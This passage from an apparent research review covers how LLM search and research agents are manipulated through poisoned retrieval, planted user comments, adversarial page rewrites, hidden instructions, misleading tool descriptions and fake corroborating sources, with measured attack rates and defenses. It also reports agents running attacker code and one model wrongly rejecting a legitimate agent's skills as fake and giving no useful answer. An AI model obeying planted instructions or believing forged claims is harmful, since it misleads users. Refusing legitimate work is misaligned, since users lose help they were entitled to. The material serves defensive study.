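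Chang and colleagues got the planted instruction retrieved by putting an opening of about ten optimized tokens in front of it. Their program tried 5,000 random openings, kept the best fifth, sampled new ones that resembled them, and repeated this for 30 rounds. It only had to submit text to the embedding model and see the resulting embedding, without access to the model's internals. This cost $0.21 per question with OpenAI's model. The planted passage reached the top five results almost every time on most collections. On the two hardest, it typically did so more than 80% of the time with a slightly longer opening.

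The attack's success depended on how well the genuine passages matched the question. The size of the collection made no visible difference. In MS MARCO, a collection of web documents, the fifth-best genuine passage had an average cosine similarity to the question of 0.82 where the attack failed and 0.75 where it succeeded. A question that many genuine pages answer well is therefore harder to attack than an obscure one.

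Another experiment tested agents that search a user's email, using a public archive of messages from the energy company Enron. The agents often reworded the user's question before searching. In one task with GPT-4o, rewording reduced the retrieval rate to 56% for a planted email that simply repeated the question, but an email with the optimized opening was still retrieved every time. Rewording alone is therefore a weak defense if the new query stays close to the old one.

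Retrieving the email was often not enough for the attack to succeed. In the test of planted answers, a single GPT-4o agent retrieved the email every time but gave the attacker's answer in at most 16% of runs. It ran the attacker's code in at most 4%. A system of several agents ran the code in 72% to 80% of cases with the optimized emails. Chang and colleagues suggest that the agent running the code trusted its teammate and never saw the email the code came from.

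These attacks still required the planter to know the user's question and have a good idea of which embedding model the system used. An opening built with a small model from Alibaba's Qwen family worked only 10% of the time against OpenAI's model. Chang and colleagues did not test systems that combine embeddings with keyword search, or that use a second model to reorder the first results. Their evidence applies most directly to email assistants and document collections, and much less to pages ranked by Google.

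### WARP: editing a page that agents already read

In the WARP study mentioned earlier, *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) looked for a way around the ranking problem. Their attack, Web Agent Retrieval Poisoning, relies on user-generated content, such as forum comments and wiki edits. If a Reddit thread already comes up for many questions on a topic, the planter only has to post a comment there.

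They measure how useful a page is to a planter by its recurrence. For an agent A, a page u and a set Q of related questions, it is

ρ_A(u; Q) = (1/|Q|) × Σ 1[u ∈ R_A(q)]

where the sum runs over the questions q in Q. R_A(q) is the set of pages that the agent retrieves for q, and the bracket counts as 1 if u is among them and 0 if it isn't. Recurrence is thus the share of questions for which the page comes up. One system, OmniThink, retrieved the same YouTube video for all 11 wordings of a question comparing two vacuum cleaners, which gives that video a recurrence of 1.

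The experiment used 176 questions in 11 clusters, on subjects such as canceling Comcast, finding brunch in Detroit and choosing a cryptocurrency. The researchers chose topics on which people value advice from online communities and somebody could profit from manipulation, so the sample doesn't represent web searches in general. They ran the questions through three open-source research systems, STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink, which used Google results and GPT-4o-mini. Between 17% and 23% of the retrieved pages were user-generated content, most of it from Reddit. For each system, at least 10 of the 11 clusters had a user-generated page that came up for two or more questions.

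For each system and cluster, the researchers picked the user-generated page that came up most often and wrote about 13 words promoting an invented product or business. A simulator added this text to the page's search snippet, normally about 25 words long, whenever the system's own search returned that page; the researchers never posted it online. In one run, Co-STORM told a user looking for Mexican food near Austin that the nonexistent restaurant Sol Azteca was highly recommended.

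Editing one page gave these results:

| Measure | Co-STORM | STORM | OmniThink |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure: the search returned the edited page | 60.6% | 76.2% | 57.4% |
| Citation: the report cited the edited page | 60.6% | 55.2% | 34.4% |
| Mention: the report named the invented product | 30.7% | 37.1% | 21.7% |
| Citation, among exposed runs | 100% | 72.5% | 60.0% |
| Mention, among exposed runs | 50.6% | 48.6% | 37.8% |

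The citation rate of 38% to 51% given earlier, which Luo and colleagues repeat, comes from the paper's abstract. The results table instead lists this range as the mention rate among exposed runs. Over all runs, 34% to 61% of reports cited the edited page and 22% to 37% named the invented product. Only reports from exposed runs named the product, so the overall mention rate is the exposure rate times the mention rate among exposed runs. For STORM, that is 0.762 × 0.486, or about 37%.

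Zhang and colleagues call exposure, meaning whether the planted page comes up in a run, the bottleneck. This is true of citations in Co-STORM, which cited the page every time it came up, but not of product mentions. In all three systems, about half or more of the reports from runs with exposure left the product out, so a larger share of runs failed after exposure than before it.

Editing three pages per cluster raised exposure to between 66% and 88% and mentions to between 33% and 46%. Editing every page that came up from the most common subreddit or forum section raised STORM's mention rate to 51%. OmniThink's exposure rate rose to 86%, but its mention rate fell to 20%. OmniThink uses embeddings to select three pieces of text for each section of its report, and this often filtered out the planted words. Mention rates also varied by product. An invented roadside-assistance company appeared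 in 45% to 100% of exposed reports, depending on the system, and an invented cryptocurrency in 0% to 30%.

Some features of the test made the attack easier than it would be in practice. The researchers chose their target pages from the systems' own searches for these same questions, and the model that wrote the planted text had seen 80% of the questions in each cluster. The simulator also put the planted text straight into the snippet. A real search engine might take weeks to index a new comment and then show a different part of the thread.

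A separate test avoided the snippet problem by giving the systems complete Reddit threads with about 130 planted words in an unfavorable position, at the end. With three pages edited per cluster, the invented product appeared in 30% to 53% of exposed reports and 18% to 31% of all reports.

### The supplements test

In June 2026, after a draft of the WARP paper came out, Koebler reported in *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search* that peptide sellers had been spamming a subreddit for biohackers to influence AI answers. Zhang and colleagues responded by testing 460 questions adapted from posts in similar communities, mostly about substances the US Food and Drug Administration hasn't approved. The simulated attacker's goal was to make Co-STORM recommend a compound that doesn't exist.

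The planted text reached Co-STORM in 21.5% of runs. Co-STORM cited it in 21.1% of runs and named the fake compound in 10%. Exposure was much lower than in the main experiment, probably because these questions were more varied and had fewer pages in common. When the text did reach Co-STORM, the fake compound appeared in 46.5% of reports, close to the 50.6% in Co-STORM's main test. The 10% rate is worrying for medical advice, but it assumes that the planted comment stays online.

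Zhang and colleagues did not measure how long such comments stay up under moderation. Reddit now uses its own AI to fight planted marketing, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Reddit Is Cracking Down on AI Marketing Slop With Its Own AI* (2026), so the comments may be removed sooner.

### Commercial research agents

Nobody knows how well WARP works on commercial products. Zhang and colleagues couldn't intercept the searches of OpenAI Deep Research or Gemini Deep Research, and they considered it unethical to post false content on the live web. They could only run the same 176 questions and examine the citations.

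User-generated content accounted for 12.1% of Gemini's citations (623 of 5,157) but only 0.4% of OpenAI's (3 of 748). Gemini also cited the same pages repeatedly, including a video about canceling Xfinity that it cited for 19 questions. This suggests that Gemini was more exposed to the attack, but citations don't show every page a product read or whether it accepted everything on the pages it cited. The tested versions are now old, since Gemini's dates from December 2025 and OpenAI's used o4-mini.

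None of the 34 studies that Luo and colleagues reviewed ran an end-to-end poisoning test on a commercial deep-research product.

### Defenses against WARP

Zhang and colleagues first considered filters that look for odd text, usually by measuring perplexity, or how surprising a language model finds a passage. Such a filter can catch the garbled passages that simple token-by-token optimization produces, although Chang and colleagues got their passages past it by repeating the planted text. WARP's planted text is ordinary, fluent prose, and 300 snippets containing it had lower perplexity on average than 300 real snippets of similar length. A filter that discards surprising text would therefore remove real comments and keep the planted ones.

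Another option is to have a language model screen each snippet. The researchers estimated that screening only user-generated content would add 7% to 11% to a system's model calls, and that screening everything would add 33% to 61%. They did not measure how much planted text screening would catch.

In tests, an attacked report resembled the clean report on the same question more closely than clean reports on related questions resembled one another, so a check for unusual reports would be unlikely to flag it. This comparison is fairly easy for an attacker to pass, since two reports on the same question should be alike anyway. But the planted recommendation typically changes only a sentence or two, so a similarity check would have little to detect.

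Dropping user-generated content blocks the attack but weakens the reports somewhat. When the researchers blocked eight large platforms, Co-STORM retrieved 10.2 pages per question instead of 12.5 and did not search for replacements. Its reports cited about two fewer sources on average. Their quality, as graded by another language model on a five-point scale, fell only slightly, from 4.30 to 4.26. Zhang and colleagues still conclude that blocking makes reports worse, because these grades mostly reflect how well the model writes and may miss the loss of first-hand experience. For example, a reader may learn more about how Comcast handles cancellations from angry customers than from Comcast. The agent also remains exposed to every other site that strangers can edit.

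## How does planted content win the ranking or the recommendation?

In the WARP simulations, agents often left the invented product out of their reports even after retrieving the text that promoted it. But planted content can also win when a model chooses among several options. Marketplace's *How easy is it to game AI search results?* (2026) reports that one researcher invented a deodorant brand and got ChatGPT to recommend it over real products.

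### Edits that raise visibility

*GEO* (Aggarwal, Kalyan and colleagues, 2023), which introduced generative engine optimization, tested nine ways of rewriting a web page. For each test question, GPT-3.5 used the top five Google results to write an answer with citations. A language model then rewrote one of the five pages, picked at random, and GPT-3.5 answered again.

They measured visibility as a page's share of the answer. A page's score is the total word count of the sentences that cite it, with each sentence's count multiplied by e^(−position/n), where n is the number of sentences in the answer, so that earlier sentences count for more. The scores are then scaled to add up to 100%. In an answer of three equally long sentences that each cite a different page, the first page gets 45%, the second 32% and the third 23%. For a second measure, they had GPT-3.5 grade each citation on qualities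 such as relevance, influence and how likely a user would be to click it.

An unedited page had an average share of 19.3%, close to the 20% one would expect with five pages.

| Edit | Share of the answer | Change in share | Change in graded impression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add quotations | 27.2% | +41% | +28% |
| Add statistics | 25.2% | +31% | +23% |
| Improve fluency | 24.7% | +28% | +13% |
| Cite sources | 24.6% | +27% | +13% |
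| Use technical terms | 22.7% | +18% | +11% |
| Simplify the language | 22.0% | +14% | +6% |
| Sound authoritative | 21.3% | +10% | +19% |
| Use unusual words | 20.5% | +6% | +6% |
| Stuff in keywords | 17.7% | −8% | +5% |

The well-known 40% figure is therefore a relative gain, from about a fifth of the answer to just over a quarter. On Perplexity, a commercial AI search engine, adding quotations raised the share from 24.1% to 29.1%.

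The edits that worked best added figures, sources and other things a careful reader would also want. But a false statistic counts as much as a true one on the measure. In one of the paper's examples, the rewrite added an unsourced claim of a 70% increase in robotic involvement over the last decade. Adding it is honest promotion if the figure is right, but a lure if somebody made it up to win citations.

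Aggarwal and colleagues also rewrote all five pages at once. Since the shares add up to 100%, one page can gain only if another loses. When every page added citations, the share of the page that Google had ranked fifth rose by 115%, and the top page's share fell by 30%. The researchers welcomed this as a chance for small sites to compete with large ones. But if Google's order contained useful information about quality, the edits partly erased it.

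*Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a later critical survey of generative engine optimization (GEO), names topical relevance and position as the two most robust factors and concludes that general heuristics don't transfer well.

### The adversarial turn

In *Manipulating Large Language Models to Increase Product Visibility* (2024), Kumar and Lakkaraju appended a string of tokens to a product's page to make a model recommend it first. They chose the tokens using the model's gradients. In *Ranking Manipulation for Conversational Search Engines* (2024), Pfrommer and colleagues used a method called tree of attacks, which needs no access to the model's internals. An attacking language model proposes several additions to a page, and the program keeps those that raise the product's rank the most. The attacking model then writes variations on them. Additions found this way also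 worked on commercial AI search engines.

*Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models* (Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2024) tested hand-written attacks on live products, including Perplexity and Microsoft's Bing Copilot. The researchers put up 50 web pages for invented cameras, books and news outlets on their own domain. Some pages contained instructions to recommend only the product on that page. The researchers could hide these instructions as white text in a tiny font. The pages ranked too low to appear in an ordinary search, so the researchers told the search engines to look on that domain.

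Bing recommended an invented camera with a planted instruction 2.5 times as often as a comparable rival. Without the attack it had always recommended both, so the attack worked by making Bing recommend the rival less often. Against real cameras from brands such as Nikon and Fujifilm, Bing recommended the invented camera 34.0% of the time without the attack and 59.4% with it. It recommended the real cameras 57.9% of the time. An explicit instruction worked best, but greeting Bing by name and praising the camera was sometimes enough.

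Instructions planted on one page can also promote another. When Nestaas and colleagues planted instructions on one news page to promote a different outlet, Bing followed them at most 25% of the time, compared with 95% to 100% for direct attacks. But in 80% of the successful cases, Bing didn't mention the page that contained the instructions, so the outlet could plausibly deny involvement. The attack worked best when Bing read that page last, so a planter doesn't always need a high search rank.

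The instruction to search one domain made these tests somewhat artificial. To test a more realistic case, the researchers added a footnote to their lab's GitHub page with the claim that GitHub was the only reliable source about the lab, then asked ordinary questions about the lab. Three models available through Perplexity repeated the claim in all 23 runs in which they had read the page. Answers about a small research lab are probably easier to manipulate than answers about cameras, since fewer pages compete. Microsoft acknowledged the problem in 2024 and was building further protections, so the rates for its current products may be quite different.

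### The sellers' prisoner's dilemma

If one seller can gain by manipulating a model, its rivals can too. This could create a prisoner's dilemma, in which each seller does better by manipulating the model whatever the other does, but if both do, they end up worse off than if neither had. The invented numbers below illustrate this with two boot shops. Each cell gives the chance that a model recommends shop A, then the chance that it recommends shop B. The two can add up to more than 100% because the model may recommend both.

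| | Shop B is honest | Shop B manipulates |
|---|---|---|
| Shop A is honest | 60%, 60% | 20%, 80% |
| Shop A manipulates | 80%, 20% | 40%, 40% |

If shop B is honest, shop A can go from 60% to 80% by manipulating. If B manipulates, A can go from 20% to 40% by doing the same. Both shops therefore manipulate, and each gets 40% instead of 60%.

Nestaas and colleagues found this pattern when they asked Bing and Perplexity to choose among four listings and varied how many contained an attack. An honest seller could gain by attacking no matter how many others already had, yet when every seller attacked, they all did worse than when nobody did. Claude 3 Opus, which they used through Perplexity, often refused to recommend anything when several listings contained attacks. Shoppers also lose, because they get either no recommendation or one that depends on who wrote the most effective attack.

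Sellers meet in the same market repeatedly, which might restrain them. *Dynamics of Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Model-Based Search Engines* (2025) models them as playing the game indefinitely. In the boot example, suppose B responds to any manipulation by manipulating forever after. If A manipulates first, it gains 20 points once and loses 20 points in every later round. If A values each round at a fraction δ of the one before, its later losses are worth 20 × δ/(1 − δ), which exceeds 20 when δ is above 0.5. Two patient shops could therefore stay honest if each can tell when the other cheats, but that would be hard in a market with hundreds of sellers and hidden text.

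The same paper concludes that capping the success rate of attacks does little to reduce the incentive to manipulate. The boot example suggests one reason. If each attack works only half the time, a lone manipulator expects 70%, an honest victim 40%, and two manipulators 50% each. Each shop still does better by manipulating, whatever the other does. The threshold for δ also stays at 0.5, because the gain from manipulating and the punishment for it both shrink by half.

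This changes if attacks are expensive. If an attack costs a shop the equivalent of 15 points, the shop would attack to gain 20 points but not to gain 10. The paper therefore suggests making manipulation more costly and building reputation systems that reward long-term honesty.

### Rewriting a page until it wins

A seller can also keep editing a page and checking the result. Caville, Kayser and colleagues (2026), in *SIREN (Luring LLMs onto the Rocks)*, automated this process:

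1. They searched the web for a request such as the top five restaurants in a city, and saved the full text of the pages found.
2. An attacking model edited one saved page that mentioned a chosen business, using one of 23 techniques.
3. The target model read all the saved pages, always in the same order, and wrote its ranked list.
4. A judging model reported the business's rank to the attacking model, which tried again, up to 20 times.

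Caville and colleagues tested four requests on each of two target models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. In seven of the eight combinations, the chosen business was missing from the original list, and in the eighth it came third out of three. They also ran the unedited pages 160 times, and the business never came first.

The edits got the business to first place in 62 of 124 trials (50%). This rate overstates how well the typical technique works, because 32 of the trials used only techniques that had already done well. In the other 92 trials, which covered all 23 techniques, the success rate was 43%.

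Sonnet was harder to manipulate than Haiku in those trials, but repeated attempts raised the success rate against both. The first attempt succeeded in 13% of trials against Haiku and in none against Sonnet. After 20 attempts, the rates were 61% and 26%. In fresh sessions, the winning edits put the business first 94% of the time with Haiku and 58% with Sonnet. For the one request where the researchers could test transfer in both directions, edits developed against Sonnet always worked on Haiku, while those developed against Haiku worked on Sonnet only 17.5% of the time.

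False ranking claims and ready-made lists in a page's visible text succeeded in 83% of trials, compared with 17% for visible instructions. Sonnet sometimes recognized the instructions as planted and named the page they came from. A model that gets better at ignoring instructions may therefore still be misled by false claims.

In one run against Sonnet, the attacking model promoted a wildlife tour operator by editing only the link titles and image descriptions on the operator's own site. General praise earned the operator an honorable mention. Sonnet had cited review counts and ratings for the rivals, so the attacking model invented a first-place ranking on a review platform and added exact review counts. The operator rose to second, though Sonnet wrote only that it "markets itself as" top-rated. Repeating the invented ranking across many links made the operator drop off the list. Once the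 attacking model removed the repeats, the operator came first, and Sonnet stated the false ranking as fact.

Caville and colleagues edited saved copies, so they did not test whether such changes would still work in a live search. They also allowed the attacking model to lie, so they did not show how much truthful edits alone could achieve.

In *Controlling Output Rankings in LLM-Based Search via Generative Engine Optimization*, Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2026) reported higher success rates with a method called CORE. They gave GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4 and Grok-3 lists of ten products from Amazon searches in 15 categories and tried to promote the last product on each list. Without added text, that product never reached the top five because the models largely kept Amazon's order. With the best type of added text, it ranked first 80.3% of the time on average.

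The researchers tried three types of text. One was a string of characters optimized on a smaller model, which put the product first roughly a third of the time. The others were an argument for the product and an imitation customer review, both of which a language model revised until the resulting ranking was close enough to the target. A filter could easily catch the strings, because their perplexity was 1,000 to 2,000, compared with about 30 for ordinary product text. The reviews were more effective and harder to detect, with a perplexity close to 30.

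### Effect and detectability

Nimase, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *GEO-Bench*, examined this trade-off more systematically by testing 15 methods under the same conditions. (Aggarwal and colleagues' set of test questions has the same name but is unrelated.) They used 729 items in lists of up to ten, and each item took a turn as the one to promote. To cancel out any preference for certain positions, they shuffled each list ten times and took the item's median rank. For a list of length L, the gain is

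(rank before − rank after) / (L − 1)

so moving from last to first scores 1. They also ran two filters. One looked for promotional words and phrases such as "top choice". The other was a language model that judged whether a description was trying to influence a ranking system, with its threshold set so that it wrongly flagged 6% of the original descriptions. The table shows results for the main ranking model, Llama-3.1-8B.

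| Method | Gain | Moved to first place | Flagged by the judge | Gain left after both filters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StealthRank (gradients) | 0.031 | 10% | 100% | 0.000 |
| RAF (gradients) | 0.026 | 6% | 55% | −0.003 |
| Tree of attacks, Llama as attacker | 0.179 | 24% | 60% | 0.054 |
| Tree of attacks, Qwen as attacker | 0.177 | 22% | 22% | 0.081 |
| Rewrite combining several GEO styles | 0.125 | 22% | 31% | 0.015 |
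| Rewrite adding quotations | 0.105 | 15% | 76% | 0.007 |
| Authoritative rewrite | 0.083 | 9% | 10% | 0.043 |

A gain of 0.179 is about 1.6 places in a list of ten. Kumar and Lakkaraju's method, which the researchers could run on only 30 items, gained 0.013. The gradient attacks did badly despite having full access to the ranking model, probably because their text had been optimized for a different ranking prompt. An attacker who knew the real prompt might do better. Feedback made a large difference. When the same Llama attacker wrote a single persuasive addition without seeing any rankings, the gain was only 0.053.

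The judge's scores separated edited descriptions from originals reasonably well for every method that gained at least 0.05. But a working filter needs a cutoff, and at this cutoff the judge missed most of the combined rewrites. If one description in 100 is a combined rewrite, and the judge flags 31% of those and 6% of the rest, about 19 in 20 flags will be false alarms. The word filter caught 74% of the combined rewrites but only 19% of the descriptions with added statistics. Perplexity did not help detect rewriting or the tree of attacks, because both made descriptions more predictable than the originals. None of the attackers had tried to evade the judge, so its results may be too favorable.

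CORE's 80% and the 24% for the tree of attacks are not directly comparable, because measured gains depend on the evaluation script and the ranking model. When Nimase and colleagues scored one set of StealthRank texts, the gain was 0.25 with StealthRank's own script and 0.05 with theirs. No method gained more than 0.099 on GPT-4o-mini.

The promoted item was sometimes the best on the list, so these figures don't show whether the buyer got a worse product. *Humanity's Last Choice* (2026) describes a newer benchmark, SafeGEO, that holds product attributes fixed and measures both promotion and recommendation quality.

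### What shopping agents prefer

Shopping agents also respond to cues that the platform controls. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) estimated how position, badges, price and ratings affect which product an agent picks from a grid. If we read its estimates as coefficients of a logit model, the standard model of choice among products, a cue with coefficient b multiplies the odds that the agent picks a product by e^b.

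In August 2025, an "Overall Pick" badge multiplied a product's odds of being chosen by 6.7 (coefficient 1.897). The badge offset a price about 2.4 times as high (e^(1.897/2.190), where −2.190 is the coefficient for the logarithm of price). A place in the top row raised the odds by 41%, while a "Sponsored" tag lowered them by 23% and a scarcity tag by 29%. In a repeat the next month, the badge offset a price three times as high, and the top row nearly doubled the odds.

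Instructions to the agent helped when they were specific enough. Telling it to ignore position still left the top row with a 52% advantage. When the instructions also told it to prioritize price, being in the top row became a slight disadvantage, and the badge offset a price increase of only about 4%.

These preferences give a dishonest seller reason to avoid ordinary advertising, because a labeled ad makes the agent less likely to buy, while an endorsement makes it much more likely to. A seller can't normally award itself a platform's badge, but it can claim one on its own site, as the attacking model did for the tour operator.

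### Choosing a tool by its description

Agents also choose among tools, which are functions they can call to fetch data or carry out a task. Each tool's provider writes the description that the model reads when choosing which one to call. Nestaas and colleagues tested this with news plugins, an early kind of tool. One plugin claimed to collect balanced news from many sources, while each of the others offered news from a single source, such as the BBC or CNN.

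Claude 3 Opus chose the balanced plugin by default, but a manipulated description could change this, in some cases raising a plugin's selection rate from 0% to over 90%. When several descriptions contained attacks, Claude went back to the balanced plugin or chose none. GPT-4 Turbo, which could call several plugins at once, mostly ignored the balanced one. Every single-source plugin could gain by attacking, but when several did, GPT-4 Turbo called them less often overall. Tool providers therefore face the same dilemma as sellers.

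Extreme claims worked, for instance that the organizations behind all the other plugins had been involved in serious crimes. Ordinary boasting, such as calling a plugin the best news source on the internet, had little effect. The researchers report that the extreme claims succeed without an explicit instruction to choose the plugin, although their published example ends with one.

A manipulated tool can do more harm than a manipulated product page. The user often can't see why the model chose the tool, and its output goes straight into the model's input.

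### One round of ranking

Nearly all of these tests have the model rank or choose only once. *Query Implied Generative Engine Optimization* (2026) notes that most GEO research also keeps the set of retrieved documents fixed, which isolates the effect of an edit but leaves out the competition among documents to be retrieved.

Success in a single round of search may not carry over to agents that keep searching. In 3,520 simulated research runs, Luo and colleagues found that generative engine optimization (GEO) and prompt injection had almost no effect on the agents' top recommendation. Inventing a criterion for comparing products worked much better, making the attacker's product the top pick in 16% to 28% of reports. A single promotional page probably loses influence partly because further searches bring in more pages, but an attacker can respond by publishing several pages that agree.

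## Why does checking several sources not always protect an agent?

Agreement among sources is good evidence when each is based on independent research, but much weaker evidence if the sources copied one another or one person wrote them all.

Suppose an agent gives a boot shop a 20% chance of being honest, or odds of 1 to 4, before reading anything about it. It then finds three recommendations, each from a reviewer who is three times as likely to recommend an honest shop as a dishonest one. Each recommendation therefore has a likelihood ratio of 3. If the reviewers are independent, the agent can multiply its odds by all three ratios, which gives 1/4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 27/4, or about an 87% chance that the shop is honest.

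| Origin of the three recommendations | Combined ratio | Chance that the shop is honest |
|---|---|---|
| Three independent reviewers | 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 | 87% |
| One reviewer and two sites that check a little before repeating | 3 × 1.5 × 1.5 = 6.75 | 63% |
| One reviewer and two sites that copy anything | 3 × 1 × 1 = 3 | 43% |
| One author who would praise the shop whatever the truth | 1 | 20% |

The sites in the second row repeat a recommendation 90% of the time if the shop is honest and 60% of the time if it isn't, so each has a ratio of 1.5. Dependent sources can therefore add some evidence. In *When experts disagree*, the philosopher Coady (2007) denies that non-independent opinions are generally worthless, and he offers a qualified defense of giving weight to the number of people who hold an opinion.

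An agent usually can't tell which row it is in. Suppose independent reviewers recommend an honest shop 60% of the time and a dishonest one 20% of the time, but there is also a 5% chance, whether or not the shop is honest, that somebody planted every review the agent found. The combined ratio for three recommendations is then

(0.95 × 0.6³ + 0.05) / (0.95 × 0.2³ + 0.05) ≈ 4.4

This gives the shop a 53% chance of being honest instead of 87%. Two recommendations would have given almost the same figure. As a run of unanimous praise gets longer, it becomes more likely that somebody planted it.

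### How models count copies

Ordinary publishing also produces many copies. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) found a near-copy at another outlet for 18.9% of 200,000 English news articles from 2017 to 2019. Most of the matches they examined came from wire services, shared ownership or syndication.

They then showed four models reports of 80 false claims about invented people, whom the models could not have learned about in training. The table gives the share of claims each model accepted as true.

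| Reports shown | Llama 3.2 (3B) | phi4 (14B) | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One report | 6% | 21% | 93% | 64% |
| Three identical copies from three outlets | 71% | 90% | 100% | 76% |
| Three identical copies from one outlet | 0% | 62% | 100% | 61% |
| Three differently worded reports from three outlets | 34% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Three identical copies, with a note that they share one source | 74% | 82% | 79% | 0% |

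Llama responded to the number of outlets, even when their text was identical. Gemini 2.5 Pro was less likely to accept claims repeated in identical text, but it accepted them every time when the wording differed. When the researchers added a note that the differently worded reports were rewrites of one story, it still accepted 36% of the claims. A forced choice between true and false doesn't explain these results, because when Gemini 2.5 Pro could also answer "unsure", it did so for 89% of the single reports but for none of the sets of three differently worded ones.

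These models are small or fairly old, but newer work has found similar results. In *EchoSpec* (2026), search agents abandoned more of their correct answers as the number of echoes grew. Knowing where the evidence came from may not be enough to protect an agent either. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026) describes models that give too much credit to several papers about one clinical trial, even when they recognize that the papers are about the same trial. Asking more agents doesn't necessarily help. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026), agents that read the same feed accepted a rumor more than half the time, both under majority voting and when a judge with access to the original material reviewed their conclusions.

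### SearchGEO

In *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (2026), Chen, Ren and colleagues tested how planted pages that agree with each other affect agents that can keep searching. Their framework, SearchGEO, pairs each of 44 requests for advice on health, finance, law and consumer technology with an invented brand for the attacker to promote. A program answered the agent's searches with saved Google results, in which planted pages replaced either the top result or the top three out of ten. If the agent then searched for something quite different, it got unaltered results from the live web.

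The researchers ran 13 models on every request under six attack conditions, for a total of 264 attacked cases per model. An attack succeeded if the final answer recommended the invented brand, even with caveats. No model recommended it in the runs without planted pages.

| Planted content | Average success, 13 models | Success on Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction hidden in a page's code | 0.3% | 2.3% |
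| False claim hidden in a page's code | 2.4% | 18.2% |
| Search snippet that the page itself doesn't support | 1.2% | 2.3% |
| One page with forged authority, such as a fake journal | 14.2% | 27.3% |
| Three pages of different types that agree without citing one another | 24.8% | 72.7% |
| A forged authority, a review citing it and a forum post citing both | 37.2% | 65.9% |
| All conditions | 13.4% | 31.4% |

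Gemini 3 Flash had the highest overall rate, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest, at 0.0%. Both three-page attacks did better on average than any one-page attack. The first two rows show that models that ignore a hidden command may still accept a false claim hidden in the same place.

The researchers varied the number of planted pages shown to Gemini 3 Flash. The attack succeeded 39% of the time with one page, 55% with two distinct pages that agreed, and 77% with three. Repeating one forged institutional page made almost no difference, which fits the finding that Llama ignored copies from a single outlet. Moving the planted pages down the results also had little effect. The higher success rate with more distinct pages doesn't prove that Gemini treated their agreement as extra evidence, though. If each page independently had a 39% chance of persuading the model, three pages would also succeed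 1 − 0.61³ = 77% of the time.

### What a zero means

Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended the invented brand in none of its 264 attacked cases. If the cases were independent and its true rate were p, the chance of this result would be (1 − p)^264, which falls to 5% when p is about 1.1%. The true rate could therefore be as high as about 1.1% at 95% confidence. Half of the cases used hidden text or misleading snippets, which hardly worked on any model, and counting only the other 132 raises the limit to about 2.2%. The real uncertainty is larger because all the cases come from the same 44 requests and so are not independent.

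The calculation also applies only to attacks like those Chen and colleagues tested, which used the same planted pages against every model and weren't revised after a failure. In Caville and colleagues' tests, attacks sometimes got past the newer Claude Sonnet 5 after repeated revision.

### Silent shifts and false rejections

An attack that fails by this definition can still change the answer. Chen and colleagues had a judging model score how far each answer had moved from a reference answer towards the attacker's goal. A score of 0.25 means the answer mentions the brand neutrally, 0.5 means it presents the brand as one option among others, and 1 means a complete takeover. They called a failed attack a silent shift if the score was at least 0.3 higher than in the same model's clean run.

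Silent shifts occurred in 15.0% of the failed attacks that used a chain of citations, and in about 6% of all failed attacks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had eight in its 264 cases. Some silent shifts may be ordinary variation between runs, because shifts this large also occurred in 2.5% of failed attacks that used hidden instructions, even though hidden instructions left the average score slightly below that of the clean runs.

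Success rates also don't reflect how often an agent rejects good options. This mattered when the researchers asked about agent skills, which are add-on packages that give an agent new abilities. A user who follows a recommendation to install a skill is installing someone else's instructions or code. In ten tasks for OpenClaw, an open-source agent, three planted sites recommended a skill that didn't exist. GPT-5.4-mini recommended it all ten times and gave the exact command to install it, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 never recommended it. But when the search results were clean, Claude rejected OpenClaw or its skills as fake or unsafe in eight of the ten tasks and gave no useful answer in any of them. GPT-5.4-mini answered all ten well.

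Across three families of skills, GPT-5.4-mini accepted 17 of 18 invented skills, GPT-5.5 accepted 16, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted none. The samples are small. Claude also made false rejections, but these seem to have been specific to OpenClaw, since it made none in smaller tests of another agent and of ordinary developer tools.

Only two of 264 attacks fooled GPT-5.4-mini in the main test, even though it searched just 1.36 times per case on average. Chen and colleagues suspect that it relied on prior knowledge. Knowledge of established password managers helps a model resist an invented one, but it's little use for judging a skill in a market that hardly existed when the model was trained. Claude Sonnet 4.6 instead flagged planted pages as possibly coordinated and answered from the remaining results.

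### Telling the agent to check

Chen and colleagues tried to make agents more careful by adding a defense prompt based on guidance from OWASP, a software security nonprofit. The prompt told the agent to rank sources by quality, treat web content as potentially hostile and accept a claim only if two or three independent sources supported it. The attacks' overall success rate fell from 31.4% to 24.6% on Gemini 3 Flash, from 20.1% to 12.9% on DeepSeek V4 Flash and from 17.4% to 6.1% on MiniMax M2.7.

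On Gemini, the prompt stopped the hidden claims completely but did not reduce the citation chain's success rate, which was 68.2% with the prompt and 65.9% without it. The citation chain supplies three sources that appear to support one another, so an agent that counts sources without tracing where their information came from could conclude that it had followed the instruction.

Bi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning*, studied what agents do between finding a claim and answering. They added 770 pages promoting invented brands to the 72,039 real web pages in their benchmark, HAE-GEO. An agent could search for titles, open pages and search again for up to ten rounds. The false claim appeared as a bare assertion, as part of a natural-looking guide or review, or with apparent ratings, certificates and user reports to support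 it. The brands, claims and number of planted pages stayed the same across versions.

Among runs in which the planted content reached the agent, the share that ended with a positive statement about the invented brand rose from 43% for bare assertions to 48% for the second version and 51% for the most elaborate pages, averaged over ten agents. The agents also became worse at recognizing the evidence as unreliable. A judging model scored this from 0 to 2, and the average fell from 1.02 for the first version to 0.33 for the third. Bi and colleagues call this the corroboration trap. The effect varied by agent, and Kimi K3 did slightly better against the third version than against the first.

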